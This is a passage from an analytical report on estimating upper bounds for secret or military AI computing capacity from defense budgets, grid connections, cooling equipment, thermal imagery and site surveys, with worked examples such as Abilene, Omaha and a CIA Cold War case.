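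The gap between requests and appropriations is less predictable because Congress usually changes the president's request and can add money as well as remove it. Final appropriations are the better input once they are public. Until then, the request is a useful substitute, but the final amount may be higher. For example, the $13 billion for intelligence in the House budget plan could be added to the amounts in the ordinary spending bills.

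### Why China's budget gives a weaker limit

China publishes a total budget for defense but not for intelligence. Its announced defense budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $245 billion, which doesn't include the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency.

The defense figure is also incomplete. In its 2024 report on China's military, the US Defense Department estimated that real spending was 40 to 90 percent higher than the announced budget. If that also held for 2025, the true total was between $340 billion and $470 billion, a range as wide as the combined US intelligence toplines.

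China has occasionally released a rough breakdown of its defense spending. A 2019 white paper divided the 2017 total into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, with about 41 percent going to equipment. The same share of the 2025 budget would be about $100 billion. At $44,500 per H100e, that would buy 2.3 million H100e in one year, more than the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated were in the whole country. The supply of chips therefore limits China's military AI much more than money does.

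The cost per H100e is also harder to estimate for China. Smuggled Nvidia chips can carry a markup, while a state-owned company might sell domestic chips or computing time to the military below cost. Local governments and state-owned companies also build data centers with their own money. If the military uses one of these data centers, the chips may never appear in the defense budget.

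## Site power: from grid connection to chip count

A data center can't run more chips than its electricity supply can support. An analyst who knows how much power a site can get can therefore calculate the most chips it could run at once, without knowing who bought them or what they cost:

maximum number of chips = available site power ÷ (PUE × IT power per chip)

Available site power is the most the site can draw from the grid plus anything it can generate itself. Dividing this by PUE removes the power used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment. IT power per chip covers the chip and its share of the server and network, and can be twice the chip's own power rating.

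A realistic size for an example is 100 megawatts. In late 2025 the Air Force offered companies land at five bases for AI data centers that would need at least that much, as MeriTalk reported. At a PUE of 1.2, a 100-megawatt site has 83.3 megawatts for IT equipment:

- 83.3 megawatts ÷ 1,472 watts ≈ 56,600 H100s
- 83.3 megawatts ÷ 2,258 watts ≈ 36,900 B300s, or about 92,000 H100e at 2.5 each

The same site could also hold no AI chips, because a grid connection limits how much power the building can draw, not what equipment it contains.

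### Power per chip and PUE

Epoch AI derives its H100 figure from CoreWeave's disclosures. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Nearly all the new ones were H100s or H200s, so

290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

This assumes that CoreWeave reported IT power and retired no chips that year. As a check, Epoch AI also added 14 percent for other IT equipment to the server's rating of 1,275 watts per chip, which gives 1,454 watts. For newer chips, it has only this calculation from server ratings, which gives 2,080 watts for a B200 (the GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems) and 2,258 watts for a B300.

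These figures all measure capacity, the power a data center sets aside so that every chip can run at full load. Actual consumption is lower, which Parshall's estimate of about 1 kilowatt per H100 takes into account. At that rate, the 100-megawatt site could run about 82,000 H100s instead of 56,600. An operator could fit in the extra chips by capping the power each one draws, which would slow them somewhat. The 56,600 figure is therefore a good estimate for a full site, but a strict upper bound would use the lower wattage per chip.

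PUE matters less, because it can't fall below 1. A site with no cooling or losses would hold only 20 percent more chips than one with a PUE of 1.2. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that PUE the H100 count would rise to about 62,000.

For a grid connection, the relevant ratio is the peak PUE, which is the total power a site is built for divided by the IT power it is built for. It tends to be a little higher than the average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

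Capacity and consumption are also easy to confuse when the evidence is an electricity bill. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. A site that averages 70 megawatts over a year could well have 100 megawatts of equipment, so an analyst who put 70 into the formula would get a limit that was too low.

### New chips on an old connection

The formula gives very different amounts of computing for different chips. For the 100-megawatt site at a PUE of 1.2:

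| Chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,472 W | 56,600 | 57,000 |
| B300 | 2,258 W | 36,900 | 92,000 |
| B200 | 2,080 W | 40,100 | 101,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 1,670 W | 50,000 | 115,000 |
| Chips planned for Stargate Shackelford | not given | not given | 216,000 |

The TPUv7 row uses the earlier estimate that a gigawatt runs about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, and assumes the gigawatt refers to IT power. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, which covers a Texas site still under construction. Epoch AI projects 3.6 million H100e there on 1,400 megawatts of IT power, or about 2,590 per megawatt.

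The newest chip isn't always the worst case. A B300 uses more power than a B200 but has about the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a site full of B200s has more H100e. (The B300 has other advantages that this unit doesn't measure.)

If the owner of a site full of H100s replaced them all with B200s, the site's computing power would rise by almost 80 percent with the same grid connection and electricity bill. With the chips planned for Shackelford, the increase would be almost fourfold. An upper bound therefore has to assume the most efficient chip the owner could have obtained by the date in question, even if the site opened years earlier with different chips.

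For December 2026, that assumption is somewhere between the last two rows. Nvidia's Rubin chips may have begun shipping since July.

Better chips also make a dangerous amount of computing easier to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100e needs about 35 megawatts if built from H100s and 20 megawatts if built from B200s, both at a PUE of 1.2. With the chips planned for Shackelford, it would need about 9 megawatts, just below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

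### Checking the conversion against known sites

Epoch AI publishes estimates of power and computing for the largest AI data centers. Dividing one by the other gives a range to compare with the formula, which predicts about 1,220 H100e per megawatt of IT power for a site full of B200s:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power, megawatts | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
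| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Four of the five are close to the prediction. New Carlisle is lower because Amazon fills its sites mostly with its own Trainiums.

This test is weaker than it looks because when Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it infers the number from the power, using much the same formula. Abilene, a campus in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is a better test because its developer, Crusoe, published figures for both power and GPUs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Oracle later said six of the eight buildings had 618 megawatts, or 103 each. With about 50,000 B200s per building, that is 2,060 watts per chip, within 1 percent of the figure in the formula.

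The 864 H100e per megawatt used for budgets also comes from Abilene. In its methodology for chip owners, Epoch AI lists the site at 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e, and 510,000 ÷ 590 ≈ 864. But its newer page for the site lists only 412 megawatts of IT power for the same amount of computing. The 590 is almost certainly total facility power mislabeled as IT power, because Epoch AI puts total power at 147 megawatts per building, and four buildings would use 588. In its April 2026 changelog, Epoch AI likewise treated 200 megawatts at Abilene as about 300 megawatts of total power.

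Abilene has about 864 H100e per megawatt of total power and 1,237 per megawatt of IT power. The figures differ because its peak PUE is about 1.43, which is high for such a large site.

This affects the budget estimates, which combined the figure of 864 H100e per megawatt with Amazon's plan to spend $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts. That is correct only if Amazon meant total power, and the price suggests it meant IT power. Amazon's plan works out to $38.5 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. At 1,237 H100e per megawatt of IT power, the full cost falls from $44,500 to about $31,000 per H100e. The two intelligence toplines would then buy 4.2 million H100e instead of 3 million, and a tenth of that money would buy about 420,000 instead of 300,000.

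The mislabeled figure also weakens one of Epoch AI's checks on its CoreWeave estimate. The check multiplies CoreWeave's 850 megawatts of IT power by 864 H100e per megawatt, which is a ratio for total power. The result, 734,000 H100e, is close to the 781,000 that Epoch AI had estimated by other means, probably because about half of CoreWeave's GPUs were older, less efficient models. Revenue is a better check. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

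### How much power a site can get

The hardest term to find for a secret site is usually the available power. Large sites get their electricity through high-voltage lines and a substation, which lowers the voltage. Both have physical limits. For the three-phase lines that carry almost all grid power, the most a line can deliver is roughly

power = √3 × voltage × maximum current

A 220-kilovolt line that can carry 1,000 amps can deliver about 380 megawatts. An analyst can often judge the voltage from the size of the towers and insulators, and the maximum current from the type of wire. The substation's transformers also have power ratings, and the lower of the two limits applies. Utilities usually install extra lines and transformers so that the site can keep running when one fails, so counting all of them gives a safe but loose upper bound on the site's power.

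Substations are fairly easy to recognize from above in the United States. In China they are often inside a building, according to Epoch AI, although the cables coming out are still visible.

The military sometimes publishes this information itself. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, written to attract developers, lists a gas pipeline and a substation with 220- and 500-kilovolt equipment just outside the fence. The base could therefore get a great deal of power, but the list doesn't show how much its connections allow it to use.

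Utility records are more specific. A company that wants a large new connection has to send the utility an interconnection request, which normally includes the peak load. Developers often request more than they end up using, or apply in several places before choosing one, so adding up requests overstates demand, which is acceptable for an upper bound. A bigger problem is that many utilities keep the customer's name confidential, and some requests come from a developer whose name doesn't identify the eventual user. Grid operators also publish totals. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024 that included many large data centers.

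Backup generators provide another estimate of a site's power. Their diesel engines pollute, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Many operators buy enough generators to carry the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that some install far fewer, a practice increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. An analyst who treated backup capacity as the upper limit on a site's power could therefore set that limit too low.

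Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at Abilene, including ones from company reports, chip counts and cooling equipment. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most reliable. An upper bound should use 190, which makes it 29 percent higher than one based on 147.

### Spare capacity and other loads

Companies usually build the grid connection before they fill the site. Abilene has a 200-megawatt substation and a 1-gigawatt one, which together could support about 1.2 million H100e if the site ran B200s at a PUE of 1.2. Both substations appeared complete by late July 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 509,000 H100e in operation, so the upper bound from the grid connection was 2.4 times the estimate. By November, when the last buildings were probably running, the connection hadn't changed and the bound was 1.2 times the estimated amount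 in operation.

Chip counts are also harder to estimate from site power at a military base or laboratory, because other activities share that power. A base may have thousands of homes, as well as workshops, radars and a hospital. Venado's 2,560 chips would need only about 4 megawatts at the H100 rate, which would be hard to notice in the electricity use of a large national laboratory.

An analyst can subtract these other loads, but only the amount they are certain to use when the chips are running:

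maximum number of chips = (available site power − minimum other load) ÷ (PUE × IT power per chip)

Without good data on the base, the safe value for the minimum other load is zero. Ordinary computers cause the same difficulty inside the data center, because general-purpose processors like those in Lynx draw power and give off heat just as AI chips do.

Spare capacity and other loads make the bound looser without making it wrong. On-site generation can make it wrong.

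### Power generated on site

At the end of 2025, Abilene's larger substation was still unfinished. An analyst who relied on the 200-megawatt one would have calculated a limit of about 203,000 H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that the campus already had 255,000. Even assuming a PUE of 1 wouldn't have raised the limit to 255,000.

One possible reason is that the substation could deliver more than 200 megawatts after an expansion in 2024, since Epoch AI thought the substation was enough for the two buildings then operating. But the campus also had five gas turbines in place by September 2025, with five more under construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* says the site runs on both grid power and its own gas plant. Outsiders know about Abilene's turbines from permits and satellite images, but a government site might have generators they don't know about.

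In November 2026 the Army asked for this kind of site, offering companies leases on nine bases for power plants and data centers. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the notice, which says a company may propose a power plant alone but the Army won't consider a data center alone. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that if the grid fails, the plant must restore the base's power within an hour and maintain it for at least 14 days.

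Some of these data centers may do classified work. The Army's first choice is hardened, isolated campuses that meet the standards for Top Secret work, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Its second choice is large commercial AI data centers with a PUE of 1.15 or less. Proposals aren't due until January 18, 2027, so none of these sites existed in December 2026.

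The power plants may still appear in utility records. In an earlier round in June, the Army wanted plants that would normally supply the commercial grid and would supply the base during outages, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. A utility would record the power such a plant sold. But if a plant generated 200 megawatts and a data center behind the same meter used 100, the utility would record only the 100 that reached the grid.

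For a site with its own generators, available power is the grid connection plus the on-site capacity. Leaving out diesel backup is usually reasonable, because running 100 megawatts on diesel would take roughly 170,000 gallons a day, or nearly 20 tanker trucks, which observers would probably notice. Gas turbines can run all year, but at that size they would burn more than 20 million cubic feet of gas a day and need a pipeline. The Army will also consider advanced nuclear reactors, which need neither a pipeline nor frequent fuel deliveries.

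Resilience requirements will make generators a less useful clue. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most US bases to be able to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. Many will need large power plants whether or not they have AI chips.

### A national electricity balance

Adding up individual sites only works for sites that the analyst has found. A national electricity balance is an attempt to avoid that problem by comparing all the electricity a country produces with all the known uses:

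unexplained electricity = generation + imports − exports − recorded consumption − estimated losses

One gigawatt running all year uses

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours

The United States consumes roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a gigawatt of secret data centers would use about 0.2 percent of that. The 20,000 H100s for a frontier-scale training run would draw 32 megawatts, or 0.28 terawatt-hours a year, which is less than 0.01 percent of national consumption.

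Official statistics are much too imprecise to reveal secret electricity consumption. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, puts transmission losses and unaccounted-for electricity at about 5 percent of supply, or around 200 terawatt-hours a year. The EIA calculates this figure by subtracting recorded uses and exports from total supply, so it includes reporting errors as well as real losses. If a tenth of it were secret consumption, that would be 20 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 2.3 gigawatts. At a PUE of 1.2, that is enough for about 2.3 million H100e in B200s.

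Even the electricity use of the known AI data centers would fit within the gap. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, some of them outside the United States, have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would use 107 to 143 terawatt-hours a year.

Even with better statistics, a secret data center wouldn't show up as a gap in the national electricity balance. The balance would mainly detect stolen or unreported electricity, and a government has little reason to steal power. If the site is on the grid, its utility meters the electricity and reports it as a sale, probably to a commercial or government customer. If the site is off the grid, neither its generation nor its consumption is in the data. The EIA's main survey of power plants covers only those connected to the grid.

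A regional balance is more promising if one site uses a large part of the local supply and the analyst can account for the other big customers. The CIA used this method on a Soviet uranium plant in the 1950s.

### How the CIA measured a Soviet enrichment plant

The plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Ural Mountains used gaseous diffusion to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. This process takes enormous amounts of electricity. The output of a given type of plant is proportional to the power it uses, so uranium production could be estimated from an estimate of the power.

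Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, published in the CIA's classified journal in 1967, describes two attempts to estimate power use in the Urals. The Soviet Union treated the region's grid as secret and censored everything published about it. One group of analysts estimated how much energy the region generated and subtracted ordinary consumption. Charles Reeves, a former power dispatcher from Boston, instead tried to work out how power flowed through the lines. CIA managers doubted that either method would produce reliable figures.

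In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. A large diagram of power stations and lines covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station because he had seen its line connections in a Soviet trade journal, and from there he identified the neighboring stations. According to a Soviet book, a 102-mile line ran from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to the city of Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and got only as far as Verkh Neyvinsk, so the line had to end at the enrichment plant there. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returning prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from American spy balloons confirmed some of the routes.

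In April 1959, Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. Three months later, photographs from a U-2 spy plane showed that the estimate was about 10 percent too high. The true figure was therefore near 900 megawatts, within the stated range.

The plant in the censored photograph was unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. The CIA's 1961 study *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* put the whole region's generating capacity at about 6,500 megawatts, and the plant used roughly a seventh as much. A 100-megawatt data center accounts for about one five-thousandth of average US demand. Reeves also knew where the plant was and what it made. An analyst looking at a data center's power supply often doesn't know whether the site has AI chips, let alone whether they do classified work.

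Reeves estimated his plant's power accurately, but estimates of uranium output based on power were much worse. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures by 1965 for the electricity going into Soviet diffusion plants. Its estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of their output, were still very uncertain because spy planes and grid diagrams couldn't show how well the machines inside worked.

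The Soviet Union was also replacing diffusion with gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity. This switch has the same effect on a power-based estimate as a switch to more efficient chips. A pilot centrifuge plant was already running at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk, when Reeves began studying the photograph. It had opened in 1957. US intelligence agencies judged in a 1964 estimate that significant centrifuge production was unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large. By the end of that year, a full industrial centrifuge plant was operating at Novouralsk.

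## Cooling equipment and satellite images

A site with hidden generators can use more power than its grid connection supplies, but it still has to get rid of the heat. Its cooling equipment therefore sets a separate limit on how many chips the site can run. Most of that equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. The current warms the circuits it runs through, and chips don't move anything or store energy from one day to the next. The energy that leaves as light in fiber-optic cables is far too small to matter here.

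If a site used more power than its cooling could handle, the temperature inside would rise until the servers slowed down or shut off. A tank of chilled water could delay this, so cooling capacity limits the power a site can use continuously, but not what it can use for a few minutes.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from pictures of its cooling equipment. The analysts first identify the type of unit. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, 24 on each unit at Abilene. The analysts then count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of each unit. They need images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer to see these details.

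To turn these measurements into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its visible features. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. It should be between 1 and the site's peak PUE. The analyst can then divide the IT power by the power per chip to estimate the number of chips, as with a grid connection.

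Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment depends on identifying that equipment correctly. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The opposite error, mistaking cooling towers for condensers, could make an upper bound too low.

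### How accurate the estimates are

The best published check of the model uses a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion, less than 1 percent above the model's estimate.

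The permit gives the flow of water, not the amount of heat, so the match is less conclusive than it looks. The conversion from flow to heat assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by twice as much, the same flow would carry away twice the heat. The permit confirms that Epoch AI judged the size of the towers correctly, but the most heat they can remove depends on how Google runs them.

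Product specifications also show that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. TechSpot reports that fan speed is a major reason, and a still image doesn't show how fast a fan can turn.

Epoch AI's errors in practice have been smaller. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it compared the model's estimates with a different reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these same reference values, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

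Another example is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts. The top of that range would have been a valid upper bound, but 67 percent above the published capacity.

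### From seven towers to a range of H100e

The Omaha building also shows how the errors carry through to a chip count. Suppose that an analyst has only the image. The seven towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, halfway between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google,

210.5 megawatts ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 megawatts of IT power

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. If this building has the same mix of chips as the rest of the site, it holds about 161,000 H100e.

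The site probably has four generations of Google's TPUs. The newest of them, the TPUv7, provides about 1,380 H100e per megawatt, so a cautious analyst has to consider a building with nothing else in it:

| Assumptions | IT power, megawatts | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1.4 times too high, site's average chips | 137 | 115,000 |
| Central estimate, site's average chips | 191 | 161,000 |
| Estimate 1.4 times too low, site's average chips | 268 | 225,000 |
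| Estimate 1.4 times too low, all TPUv7s | 268 | 370,000 |
| Cooling twice the modeled capacity, no overhead, all TPUv7s | 421 | 581,000 |

Only the last row is suitable as an upper bound, because the factor of 1.4 covers just 80 percent of cases. That bound is 3.6 times the central estimate because both the cooling and the chips are uncertain.

The top row isn't a minimum either, because the owner could have installed the towers before buying the chips.

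Chip type matters even more in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Inner Mongolian site at 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts of IT power. That is only about 480 H100e per megawatt, because the site uses Huawei's less efficient Ascend chips. A secret site with the same IT power could hold about 207,000 H100e if it used smuggled B200s.

### Measuring the heat itself

The number of cooling towers shows how much heat a site could remove. The site may actually remove much less, because data centers usually have spare cooling units and AI sites run below full load on average. As with electricity, installed capacity is the safer figure for a bound on hardware. Evidence of heat actually removed helps estimate how much of the hardware is running.

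Thermal infrared satellites provide some of that evidence. They measure radiation from roofs, equipment and the ground, from which an analyst can work out surface temperatures. For many years the public images were too coarse for single buildings:

- The thermal sensors on the Landsat 8 and 9 satellites have a resolution of 100 meters, and *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection* (2026) gives their return time as 16 days.
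- ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has a resolution of about 70 meters.
- HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. It began commercial operations in June, as SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) announced.

A facility with 10,000 H100e can fit into about 2,000 square meters, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That area would fill a fifth of one Landsat pixel or about 160 HotSat-2 pixels.

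In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The image clearly showed rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and the company could tell which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. An analyst could use such an image to check whether a finished building is in use. But SatVu, which sells these images, didn't estimate the site's power in megawatts. Power is hard to estimate from surface temperature, which also depends on wind, sunlight and the material. Cooling towers are especially difficult because most of their heat leaves in water vapor and the tower itself may be only slightly warmer than its surroundings.

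The Rockdale site also happens to be a bitcoin mine. Nothing in the heat pattern would distinguish it from a site with AI chips.

Repeated images may be more informative than a single one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature varies little over the day because their chips run constantly. Landsat passes far too rarely for this, but HotSat-2 can take images by day and by night.

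Water records measure heat more directly, at sites that cool by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so each megawatt of heat evaporates roughly 9,500 gallons a day:

average heat in megawatts ≈ gallons evaporated per day ÷ 9,500

At full load, the cooling towers on the Omaha building would evaporate about 2 million gallons a day. An analyst with the site's water bills could subtract the water sent to the sewer from the water supplied, and use the difference to estimate the site's average heat output for each billing period. This estimate would be somewhat low because, in cold weather, some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water.

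The Omaha permit can't be used this way. Its figure of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 208 million gallons a day, is the water that circulates through the towers, and only about 1 percent of that evaporates. Treating all of it as consumed would make the heat estimate about a hundred times too high. The figure is also a design value, so it can help check the size of the towers but not how heavily they are used. Water records are also of little use for sites such as Abilene, whose air-cooled chillers need hardly any water.

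### Why images don't identify AI chips

An image of cooling equipment shows roughly how much heat a building can produce, but not what produces it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

According to Epoch AI, a large AI data center usually has cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators beside it, and a substation nearby. These features help distinguish it from a warehouse of the same size, which tends to have only trucks and loading docks. But a bitcoin mine can share some of these features, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts.

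Images taken during construction can reveal a little about a building's interior. The Federation of American Scientists notes that before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand. Images also show when a building can't yet hold any chips. In April 2025 the developer of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows even the foundations unfinished. The steel doesn't seem to have been nearly complete until August.

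The cooling method doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's model doesn't cover it, although one such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Amazon has announced the largest known plan for classified AI computing. If its classified regions use the standard design, an analyst can't put an upper limit on their compute by counting fans. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

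### Cooling that is shared or out of sight

Universities, hospitals and laboratories often pipe chilled water to several buildings from one central plant, so the capacity of its cooling towers sets an upper limit on the heat from the whole campus. As with a military base's electricity, the safe choice is to assign all of that heat to AI chips. An analyst who looked only at the computer building could underestimate the computing inside, because the building might have no cooling equipment on it.

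Cooling towers are also less conspicuous on large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers would therefore stand out on a small building but might not on a hospital or a factory.

A site beside a large river may not need towers, because it can pump river water through heat exchangers and return it slightly warmer. The average rise in the river's temperature is

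temperature rise = heat ÷ (river flow × heat capacity of water)

A 100-megawatt site would warm a river that carries 500 cubic meters per second by about 0.05°C. The water near the outlet would be warmer, but the operator could spread the discharge over a wide area. The intake and outlet might still be visible. Their size would indicate how much water the pipes could carry, but as in Omaha, the heat would also depend on how much the water warmed.

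The same calculation works for the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a hypothetical seabed cluster of 100,000 H100e that would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Even if the cluster were only 100 meters wide and its heat stayed in the top 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second would limit surface warming to about 0.3°C. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, the warming could be 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be easier to see.

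HotSat-2's sharper images wouldn't solve this problem. Measuring sea temperature accurately requires two specific infrared channels to correct for moisture in the air. HotSat-2 works at other wavelengths, and the satellites that have both channels produce much coarser images.

Underwater sites are still an unlikely choice, because large clusters need constant repairs. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. They think a government would find it easier to put chips in a mine or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building. A mine would still have to release its heat through ventilation shafts or into water, since rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb many megawatts for long. But an analyst who didn't know about the shafts or pipes would have no cooling equipment to count. Seismic and other geophysical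 sensors, which governments already use to look for underground construction, may work better than looking for the heat.

For an upper bound, the possibility of unseen cooling equipment matters more than errors in the fan model. Doubling the estimated capacity of the visible equipment covers the worst error suggested by the specifications, but no such factor covers equipment that the analyst hasn't seen.

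### Sites that nobody has found

Adding up the estimates for each site limits only the number of chips at listed sites, however good those estimates are. Epoch AI's map of AI data centers opened in November 2025 with about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 percent of deployed capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79 percent. Even at the top of that interval, the map would omit about a fifth of the world's capacity. A fifth of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 alone would be 4 million.

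Most of the missing computing power is probably commercial and not especially secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It finds many sites through company announcements, news reports and social media posts, and sometimes finds one while searching for another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park, its analysts found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

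Analysts can also recognize a company's building style. Epoch AI knew that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and found them by comparing buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret site with an unusual design, in a county that no news report had mentioned, would be much harder to find.

An earlier survey had similar gaps. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public information on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They estimated that these made up 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The coverage was very uneven:

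| Group | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s | 20–37% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Apple's H100s | 0% |
| China's total 16-bit computing power | 10–20% |

The differences mostly reflect how willing companies are to publicize their hardware. Nvidia's customers often announce their new machines, while Google had little reason to describe TPUs that it didn't sell to others. Pilz and colleagues also suspect that Chinese companies stay quiet to avoid attention from US regulators.

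Small sites are also likely to be missing because satellite images may not reveal them. The claim that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts rests on a single open study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limitation and note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that even a site with 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out with full confidence if a government is actively hiding it.

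### Comparing two lists

Chip sales give one estimate of how much a map is missing. Another method needs only two lists of sites, made independently. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For data centers, one list might come from permits and the other from satellite images. Then

total number of sites ≈ sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both

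Suppose permits reveal 60 sites and satellite images reveal 50, with 30 on both lists. The permit list contains 30 of the 50 sites found in images, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of all sites, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Together, the lists contain 80 different sites, so about 20 are missing from both.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other, and if each list gives every site a similar chance of inclusion. Secrecy breaks both conditions. If the country also has 40 classified sites, with no public permits and no visible cooling equipment, neither list changes. The estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140, and 60 sites are missing from both lists instead of 20.

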